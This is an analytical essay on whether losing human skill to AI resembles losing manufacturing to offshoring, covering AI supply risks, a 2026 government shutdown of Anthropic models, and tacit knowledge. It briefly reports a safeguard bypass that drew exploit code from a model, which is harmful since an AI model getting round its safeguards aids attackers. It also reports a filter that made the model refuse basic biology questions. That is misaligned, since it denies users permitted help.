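# How Losing Human Skill to AI Differs from Losing Manufacturing to Offshoring

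## What does the comparison with offshored manufacturing claim?

Offshoring means moving production to another country, whether to a firm's own plant there or to a foreign supplier. Reshoring means bringing it back. Over several decades, the United States and much of Europe moved a good deal of manufacturing abroad or let it lapse, and governments that later wanted parts of it back found that recovering them was slow and costly. Some writers expect the same trouble with artificial intelligence. AI systems now do much of the programming, translating and analysis that people used to do, and people may stop practising or learning a skill because AI does the work (AI displacement of skill). A company or country that later needs the skill could find that nobody still has it.

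If the comparison holds, it is a reason to pay some people to keep practising work that AI does more cheaply. That would be expensive, so it matters how accurate the comparison is.

Denis Stetskov, who manages software engineering teams in Ukraine, gives one of the fullest statements of the comparison in his essay *The West Forgot How to Make Things* (2026). He takes his examples from weapons: the Stinger missile, artillery shells, and Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the US government struggled to reproduce after its makers retired. In each case, he sees an institution build a capability over decades, find something cheaper, let the supply of trained people dwindle, enjoy the savings, and then meet a crisis in which it needs what it gave up. In defence, the cheaper option was to buy fewer weapons after the Cold War, and the money governments saved was called the "peace dividend".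 In software, he argues, the cheaper option is AI. Companies hire fewer beginners because AI does beginners' work, and in five to ten years they will lack the senior engineers those beginners would have become.

He is less sure of this than his title suggests. He concedes that AI may become good enough for the bet to succeed, and he declines to guess what models will be able to do in 2031.

Stetskov's main cases do not involve offshoring. The Stinger stayed with its American manufacturer, and European ammunition plants shrank or closed because armies had stopped ordering much. The worry about offshoring is older. In *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Harvard Business Review, 2009), Harvard Business School professors Gary Pisano and Willy Shih argued that the United States had to restore its ability to develop and manufacture high-technology products at home. Their central idea was the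 industrial commons, meaning the suppliers, trained workers, engineers and shared know-how that many manufacturers in a region draw on. Shih explained the name to Harvard Magazine by comparing the commons to the shared pastures of a farming town. Companies had let capabilities go because they did not matter to them individually, but those capabilities turned out to be critical for anyone who wanted to enter certain new technologies. According to Big Think's summary of the professors' argument, the commons shrinks once firms outsource, as suppliers close or move, engineers learn other skills, and local colleges drop training courses.

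Some of the knowledge lost when the engineers leave is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it into words, and perhaps cannot. An experienced machinist may hear that a cut is going wrong but be unable to describe the sound, so nobody can pass on that skill in a manual.

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work one would have learned from. Stetskov describes both but worries mostly about never-skilling, though he does not use the word. He fears a generation of programmers who can instruct an AI system but cannot tell what it got wrong. Never-skilling is much harder to recover from, because an employer can bring a rusty expert out of retirement but has no such expert to call on if nobody learned the skill.

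### The argument in four premises

Without its examples, the argument runs like this:

1. People give up a capability because a substitute is cheaper.
2. The substitute may fail, or someone may withhold it.
3. The capability then takes years to rebuild.
4. Going without it for that time costs more than keeping it would have.

The conclusion is that it is worth keeping some of the capability in practice, even while the substitute is cheaper.

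The premise about price is the least controversial. Shih's pasture analogy explains why decisions based on price can harm a whole country even when no single firm has made a mistake. A company that drops a skill keeps the savings, but much of the later loss falls on other companies, customers or the state.

The premise about failure applies differently to manufacturing and AI. In manufacturing, the fear is usually of an interruption, which everybody notices because shipments stop. One of the 2009 article's two authors later wrote in American Compass' *On Research & Development* that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed American dependence on "interruptible foreign sources" for goods from telecommunications equipment to auto parts, as well as a lost ability to make critical medical supplies. Stetskov describes a different failure in software, where the AI system keeps producing code but too few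 people can still see what is wrong with it. The two failures call for different skills, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

Stetskov's rule, drawn from defence, is that rebuilding a lost capability takes three to five years for simple systems and five to ten for complex ones. His cases fit the rule, but he picked them because they went badly. Countries have also dropped capabilities they never needed again, and few people write about those. His cases therefore show that recovery can be slow, but not how often it is.

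The premise about cost has the weakest support of the four. Kota and Mahoney (2020) cited the pandemic's damage to argue for a new cabinet-level agency to rebuild the American industrial commons, and Stetskov writes that the bill for past savings "came due in Ukraine". But to know whether keeping the capability would have been cheaper, we would also need to know the cost of staffing idle production lines for twenty or thirty years, which Stetskov does not estimate.

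A rough formula shows what it would involve. Let k be the yearly cost of keeping the capability in practice, p the chance in any year that the substitute fails, L the loss for each year without the capability, T the years that rebuilding takes, and R the cost of rebuilding. Keeping it pays when

k < p × (L × T + R)

In an invented example, the substitute has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, a failure causes losses of $10 million a year, and rebuilding the skill takes four years and costs $10 million. The right-hand side is then $1 million, so the skill is worth keeping if that costs less than $1 million a year. If rebuilding takes one year instead of four, the figure drops to $400,000. The formula assumes that the substitute remains unavailable until people have rebuilt the skill. If it is restored sooner, the losses end sooner, and a slow rebuild matters much less.

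### Three attempts to rebuild

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile made by the American company Raytheon. Western countries sent thousands of them to Ukraine after the Russian invasion of February 2022, and the United States then had to replace the ones it had sent. That April, Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, told analysts that the Defense Department had not bought a Stinger in about 18 years and that some components were no longer on the market, as Janes reported. Raytheon had stopped production earlier, but according to SpaceWar, a $340 million order for a foreign customer in 2021 had already led it to begin a restart, so Stetskov's description of the production line as shut down in April 2022 is a little too strong.

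The Army signed its own contract on 25 May 2022. Inside Defense reported that it was worth $625 million and covered 1,300 missiles, with production to run through June 2026. The company's press release also gives 1,300 missiles, but Defense One (2023) gives 1,700. GovConWire reported that the money also paid for test equipment and for updating obsolete components.

A year later the Raytheon executive Wes Kremer told Defense One that missiles would take about 30 months to start coming off the line, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train its employees. The company had brought back retired workers in their 70s to teach and taken old test equipment out of warehouses. Hayes said engineers were also redesigning circuit cards and other parts.

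Stetskov concludes that the delay came from people who had retired without successors. The retired teachers are good evidence for that, especially since, by his account, the paper schematics had survived but were not enough. But redesigning the electronics would have taken time even if all the experienced workers had stayed. The old line also may not have been the right thing to preserve, since a newer capability sometimes replaces a lost one. Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Start NGSRI Production In FY '28* describes a replacement for the Stinger, and the Army wants 11,000 of the new missiles over ten years.

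Europe's artillery shells are a different case. According to Stetskov, the European Union promised in March 2023 to send Ukraine one million shells within twelve months. Europe could then make 230,000 a year, and Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 7,000 a day, enough to use up a year's output in five to seven weeks. Europe delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million in December 2024, nine months late.

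Stetskov gives many reasons for the difficulty in producing shells. France had stopped making propellant in 2007 and restarted only in 2024. Europe had one major TNT producer, in Poland. A Danish plant had closed in 2020, and the industry was set up to make small batches of expensive products. Nearly all of these reasons are a lack of plants, materials or orders. Stetskov's summary of the defence cases, "Money was never the constraint. Knowledge was," therefore doesn't fit his own evidence on shells.

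The Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and others, is a successful case of reshoring. The firm is foreign, but the plant counts as reshoring for the United States because much advanced chipmaking had moved to East Asia. TSMC chose the Phoenix site in 2020. In December 2022, it scheduled its first factory there, or fab, to begin production in 2024 and a second in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* reports that the company had trouble finding skilled staff to install equipment and settling safety and management issues with workers, and that it delayed the first fab's start to 2025. Hawkins (2024) reported that the second had slipped to 2027 or 2028.

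The first fab beat its revised schedule. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) dates the start of high-volume production there to the fourth quarter of 2024, within the year the company originally named. The fab's yield, the share of chips that work, was reportedly higher than Taiwan's in early production, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* now describes yields as comparable. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

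The second fab's structure was complete in 2025, but TSMC does not aim for volume production there until the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) put the arrival of equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Arizona's success has not made it self-sufficient or as cheap as Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin in the early years and 3 to 4 later. Revenue in Arizona passed NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of the company's total, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). According to the same report, some AI chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a usable component.

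### Which causes of delay carry over to knowledge work

Five causes of delay recur in these cases, usually several at once: too few skilled people, unrecorded know-how, missing suppliers, obsolete parts and tooling, and uncertain demand. How much each one applies to programming, medicine or law varies widely.

The shortage of skilled people carries over to AI most directly, because a hospital cannot hire radiologists whom nobody trained. Stetskov estimates that a beginner in software needs three to five years to become a competent mid-level engineer and five to eight to become a senior one, and he thinks neither money nor AI can shorten this. The estimates are plausible for ordinary careers but less informative about an emergency, when learners might train full-time on the few tasks that matter most. He also gives no evidence that AI could not help to teach them.

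Unrecorded know-how could also slow recovery. How much depends on codifiability, the extent to which people can write down the knowledge a task needs so that someone else can do it from the record. Software teams leave far more of a record than missile workers did. Stetskov replies that his own teams document everything, and that this works today because the readers have the expertise to act on it.

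Recovering a skill lost to AI mostly doesn't depend on suppliers. Someone who wants to write programs again needs a computer, but doesn't need a supplier such as a propellant plant. The human side of the commons can still be lost, though. If colleges close their courses and experienced practitioners find other work, learners will lack teachers much as a factory lacks parts.

Obsolete tooling also matters little. An office that has rebuilt its procedures around AI may have dropped the software, forms and staffing that people would need to do the work themselves, but replacing these would probably take only weeks or months. A large body of AI-written code that no person has ever understood would be an exception, because even people with good general training would have to learn the system before they could maintain it.

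Uncertain demand may be worse for knowledge work than for manufacturing. Raytheon had little reason to maintain a full production line for the Stinger missile when its main customer had not bought any in 18 years, but it now has Stinger contracts running to 2030 and 2031. TSMC sped up its Arizona schedule because customers wanted the chips. Few people, however, would spend five years learning a skill that AI performs for a fraction of the wage, just in case of an emergency. Even during an interruption, students would have to consider that the AI system might come back before they finished the course.

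### When a difference between the cases counts

Manufacturing and knowledge work differ in many ways, but listing the differences does not refute the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. It is hard to know which similarities and differences are relevant to that conclusion.

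The philosopher Mary Hesse gave an influential account of scientific analogy in 1966. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she held that a fruitful analogy matches similar parts across two domains, while causal relations connect the parts within each. In her example, echoes in sound correspond to reflections in light, and pitch corresponds to colour. These matches support a prediction about light only if whatever produces the effect in sound could also be at work in light. A difference, or disanalogy, therefore weakens the analogy when it affects something the causal relation depends on. In Paul Bartha's later, more explicit version, the person arguing must first state the link between cause and result in the familiar case, then check that nothing known prevents the same link from holding in the new one.

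The first premise links a lower price to a decision to stop paying for the skill. Offshored goods were cheap because foreign wages were low, and AI is cheap because computation is, but this difference doesn't undermine the premise. A manager who stops hiring junior programmers is responding to the gap in cost, whatever its source.

The need for physical inputs does matter, so the four years that shell production took to recover cannot serve as an estimate for programming. Shell production was slow to recover because of propellant, explosives and closed plants, and programming depends on none of these. Recovering programming skill might still take four years, because people learn slowly, but that is a separate claim about training and needs its own evidence. In the formula above, T therefore has to be estimated separately for programming.

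The differences between offshoring and AI can also make the worry about losing skill stronger. When TSMC brought chip manufacturing to Arizona, its engineers in Taiwan were already doing that kind of work every day. Offshoring had moved the skill, so people elsewhere could still teach it. If AI takes over a task everywhere at once, there may be nobody left who can teach it.

Settling such questions requires facts about each domain: who can cut off an AI system, how much of a task survives in records, and how fast people can learn it again. A formula for analogies is not enough. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that general templates for analogical reasoning, including Hesse's and Bartha's, are never complete enough to separate good inferences from bad, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal schema exists.

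## Is AI capability domestic and always at hand?

The argument's second premise is that the substitute may fail or be withheld. This is easy to accept for offshored manufacturing, because the factory is in another country, its output is limited, and nobody can build a second one quickly.

Access to AI looks much more secure than access to offshored manufacturing. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Unlike a factory, it can be copied to another data centre for almost nothing. Several companies sell models of similar ability, so a customer who loses access to one can buy another. Some developers also publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

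The leading AI models perform similarly on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. In its May 2026 figures, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

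But to use a model's weights, someone has to run them in a data centre with electricity and chips, and the law has to allow it. Competing models may still depend on the same chips or the same government.

### Weights, providers, data centres and power

Customers of a leading closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to computers that the developer or a partner runs. The weights are unlikely to disappear, but customers lose access whenever the company stops serving them. Users of an open-weight model hold their own copy, which keeps working whatever happens to the developer. If they have suitable computers ready, they can start it within minutes.

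A provider might go bankrupt, retire a model or fall out with a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Rival models remain available after such a dispute, and switching a program to one may take only minutes. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises them to check first whether customer commitments, data rules or validation procedures require a review. In a bank or a hospital, a review could plausibly take weeks.

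The data centres belong to the AI companies or to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a fire or software fault shut one down, other sites could take over within hours, provided they had the model's weights and enough spare chips. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in British financial firms, Shelby (2026) warns that few companies supply the leading models and that the infrastructure they run on is even more concentrated. A bank might buy from two AI companies as a safeguard and find that both use the same cloud. Its competitors may also rely on the same suppliers, which the bank cannot tell from its own contracts.

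AI runs on electricity from grid operators and power companies. A regional blackout leaves data centres elsewhere running. A long national blackout could stop most AI in the country, but it would also stop the computers and phones that knowledge workers need. Human skill would then help only in work that people can do without those devices, such as nursing. AI service would return roughly when the power did, well before anyone could retrain.

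### Chips made in Taiwan

AI depends directly on an offshored industry, chip manufacturing. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design leading AI chips, but according to the German broadcaster DW, TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan.

The Arizona plant has reduced this dependence only a little. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting, cites the chip analyst Handel Jones, who estimates that Arizona produces about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month. TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. Jones estimates that Arizona provides 10 to 12 percent of the company's global supply, a figure that seems to cover only advanced wafers.

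Arizona's manufacturing process is also about two generations behind Taiwan's best, and will probably still be two behind when the second fab opens in 2027. The lag is partly deliberate, because TSMC prefers to introduce new processes near its research laboratories and Taiwanese rules require its overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind.

AI chips need advanced packaging to join processors to fast memory, and this market is even more concentrated. TSMC has about 95 percent of it, according to yam News' *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026), which summarises The New York Times. The Biden administration backed an American packaging research centre with $1.1 billion, but the project did not continue.

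More capacity is planned. TSMC aims to have advanced packaging in Arizona by 2029, and Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, reports a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand packaging there. In July, the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) put TSMC's planned American investment at $265 billion and its planned facilities at 12. TSMC broke ground on the latest expansion on 4 December 2026, with President Trump due to speak, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

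A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave the installed ones running. Capacity would stop growing, prices would rise, and data centres would struggle to replace chips that failed. Recovery could take longer than for any other layer, since even TSMC needed more than four years from choosing its Phoenix site to high-volume production. But because the decline would be slow, someone who began retraining when the shipments stopped might be competent before the installed chips wore out.

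### The shutdown of June 2026

A legal order works much faster. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's intervention to the Amazon report. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a bypass that a well-known figure published on X on 10 June.

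The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control, a rule restricting what may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

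Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Americans lost access too, although the order did not target them. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that two weeks later, on 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then through the cloud companies. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious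 activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

The case can support the worry about dependence. A company that had built Fable 5 into its software lost access on Friday evening without notice. Switching to a competitor may not always help, because the same government can restrict several providers. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Greenberg Traurig called the Fable 5 order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and advised companies to prepare for controls on others.

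The shutdown can also support the opposite view. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but a slightly weaker model from the same company and open-weight models were available throughout. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded scores on 17 June, during the shutdown, from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 to Fable 5's 60 and matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic found that several weaker models could even do the work that had prompted the order, identifying the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models so others could check.

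The formula from the previous section shows how much the length of an interruption matters. In that section's invented example, going without the capability costs $10 million a year, so a 19-day interruption would cost about $520,000. If the chance of such an interruption is 2 percent a year, avoiding it is worth about $10,000 a year, compared with $1 million when the loss lasts through a four-year rebuild. Services in which people could die within an hour need a different calculation, because their losses do not build up evenly.

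I don't think either reading is wrong, but the case is much better evidence of how quickly access can end than of what happens when people depend on it.

Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Nobody loses a skill in that time, and few companies could have reorganised their work around the model. An order against a model people had relied on for two years, or against all of one company's models, would be a harder test.

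Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had added to block the reported bypass. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### Domestic for two countries

The June dispute was between the US government and a US company, so the United States could at least settle it at home, as few other countries could have. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. "Domestic" therefore describes AI well in the United States, fairly well in China and poorly in most other countries.

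A British company that uses Claude is importing a service, even if the data centre is in London. The June order blocked users by nationality, so local servers would have made no difference. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) called the implications for the country severe, because companies that build on American models would fall behind if such blocks became frequent. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch".

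Open-weight models offer such countries a partial solution, but many of the best ones are Chinese, and Beijing has begun to consider export limits of its own. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

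On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, from advanced large models to agents, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The proposed bans include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, and some AI chip designs, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules, and that the commerce ministry called the revision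 routine and not aimed at any country.

The draft restricts foreign users less than its number of entries suggests. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes transferring a technology from giving access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. EconoTimes adds that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, but that the draft itself could still change.

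Foreign governments could also cut off their own users' access to Chinese models. The consultancy Trivium China noted on its podcast that Washington was moving to restrict the entry of Chinese open models just as Beijing was moving to restrict their export. American alternatives exist, such as Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026.

These measures could stop new versions from arriving, but none would erase a copy that someone has already downloaded. If open-weight models are four months behind the leading models and releases stop for a year, a user who depends on them ends up about 16 months behind. That may be acceptable for a fallback, since people were already paying to use the leading models for real work 16 months earlier.

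### How good a substitute open weights are

Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, but it varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) adds that the gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks.

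For much office work, a model several months old is probably good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, the main fallback during the June shutdown, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so these counts probably overstate how well its model compares.

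In security work, by contrast, a defender needs a model about as good as the attacker's. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who had to go back to last year's model would face attackers with a more capable one.

The best open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters alone fill 1.4 terabytes, about as much memory as ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. A hospital without such chips would have to rent them, and would then depend on a data centre again.

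Smaller models are far easier to keep at hand. The programmer Willison (2026) ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop in November 2026. In the same compressed format, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. An organisation that wants a fallback could therefore store a small model cheaply, but it would need to test the model on its own work before an emergency.

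### When AI becomes too expensive

A steep price rise is a partial loss of access. Suppose a clinic pays $1,000 a month for AI that writes up patient notes, and the price rises to $5,000. The clinic can still buy the service, but may use it only for the most complicated cases and need people to write the other notes.

Something similar happened on a small scale when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic at first let subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. After users complained, the company extended this included access to 12 July.

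A provider cannot charge much more than its customers' next best option costs, whether that is a rival model, an open-weight model or a skilled person. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent cheaper. For work that open models do well, their prices limit how far closed providers can raise theirs. For work that only the very best models can do, the limit may be the cost of hiring a person, and that limit disappears if nobody has the skill any more. Human skill can therefore be valuable even if the AI never fails, because it gives customers an alternative to paying a high price.

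Open models offer less protection when the cost of chips or electricity rises, since whoever runs them has to pay for both.

### Losses that would hit every substitute

Having several providers protects a customer only if they fail separately. Let q be the chance of losing any one provider for a long period in a given year, n the number of providers, and c the chance of an event that removes all of them together. When these chances are small, the chance of losing everything is roughly

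p ≈ c + qⁿ

If each of three providers has an invented 5 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three separately is 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. If the chance of a single event removing them all, c, is 0.5 percent, that event accounts for nearly all of the risk, and a fourth provider would make almost no difference. The total risk, p, is then about 0.51 percent instead of the 2 percent in the earlier example, so keeping the human skill is worth about $256,000 a year instead of $1 million. The decision depends mostly on c, which nobody has measured.

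A legal order could cut off access to many models at once. Washington could restrict every American model above some level of capability, or bar a country from using them. Downloaded open weights would still work, but a government could also make it illegal to use them, and most hospitals and banks would comply. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can strip the safeguards from open models, which gives governments a reason to consider such a ban.

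An interruption to the chip supply from Taiwan would gradually affect every developer that relies on TSMC. A widespread network failure would cut off access to every model that runs in a distant data centre, but a small model stored on a laptop would keep working.

If even one large provider failed, its customers would all turn to the remaining ones, which might not have enough chips to serve them. TSMC already can't meet demand for advanced chip packaging, according to yam News, so nobody could add much capacity quickly. The other providers would probably ration access or raise prices, which would also affect people who had never used the failed model.

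People might also withdraw AI deliberately if they found a danger common to all the leading models. Spare copies would not help, because they would have the same fault.

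## Is knowledge work easier to recover from written records?

If every AI substitute did disappear, the loss would last until people could do the work themselves again. Knowledge work seems easier to recover than manufacturing because programmers, lawyers and doctors leave files, whereas a closed foundry leaves only an empty hall. If the files contain everything the work requires, newcomers could study them and start again, so a country could let the skill lapse at little risk.

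To call knowledge work more codifiable than manufacturing is to make up to four claims:

- People have kept its products, such as programs, contracts and diagnoses.
- They have written down the rules for doing it.
- They have written down their reasons for choosing one solution over another.
- A newcomer can learn to do the work from these records alone.

A quick recovery depends on the last of these, which can be false even when all the products survive. Suppose a translation agency has kept every Japanese contract it translated, along with the English version. Its style guide has some rules, such as how to write dates and company names, but nobody recorded why a translator softened "shall" to "shall endeavour" in a clause the parties had disputed. Someone who knows no Japanese could read the archive for a month and still be unable to translate a new contract. They would need years of language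 study, and although the archive would be good practice material, it wouldn't teach them the language well on its own.

### Knowledge that people cannot or do not write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and the resulting turn pushes the bicycle upright. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the turn that keeps the balance has

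curvature = g × tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the cyclist needs a quarter of the curvature. The rule is correct, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it. So people can have the rules in writing and still lack the skill. How much of a particular job resembles cycling is a separate question, and for filling in a tax return the answer may be very little.

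The sociologist Harry Collins found the same gap among trained scientists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser first built in Canada. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built the laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who changed jobs. Talking to somebody who had only read about the laser did not help. Some of the difficulty came from secrecy, though, because competing laboratories held back details.

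The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray thought people used the word "tacit" far too freely. They argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that a lot of knowledge is unwritten because nobody has found it worth the cost of writing down. The first person to codify a task has to work out a vocabulary and a way of describing it, which is expensive, but copying the result costs almost nothing. They also pointed out that a group may have absorbed its manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more, and an observer may then wrongly conclude that the knowledge was never written down.

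On this view, an organisation can recover faster by paying for better records. In the first section's invented example, a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and costs $10 million for each year of rebuilding, so records that shorten the rebuilding by one year are worth $200,000 a year. But people can't write down knowledge they don't realise they have.

### Naur's view of programming

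The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, which he called a theory. He regarded the program text and its documentation as by-products. On this view, software is not a favourable case for recovery from written records, even though the product is itself a text.

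One of his cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second team had the annotated program text, written discussions of the design and access to the first team. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, overlooking facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first team spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first team's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

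Naur's other case was a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years. They relied on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had the manuals and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

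According to Naur, someone who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of it deals with, justify why the piece is as it is, and work out how to change it when needs change. Making changes depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he thought nobody could reduce that kind of resemblance to rules. Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may go on running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for changes. He called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible".

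Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the second team did finish its compiler. Naur's argument is also about understanding a particular program, which the second team lacked even though its members knew how to program. A company that loses its AI might therefore have to find or train competent programmers and then have them learn its systems. By Naur's definition, AI-written code that no person has ever understood is dead from its first day, but people may not notice while the AI is still there to make changes.

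### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if a whole generation passed without anyone designing nuclear weapons or training new designers, building a bomb again would partly mean reinventing it. They were responding to the claim, often made, that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks. Their definition of tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, covers both what Polanyi's cyclist cannot put into words and the undocumented routines that interested the economists.

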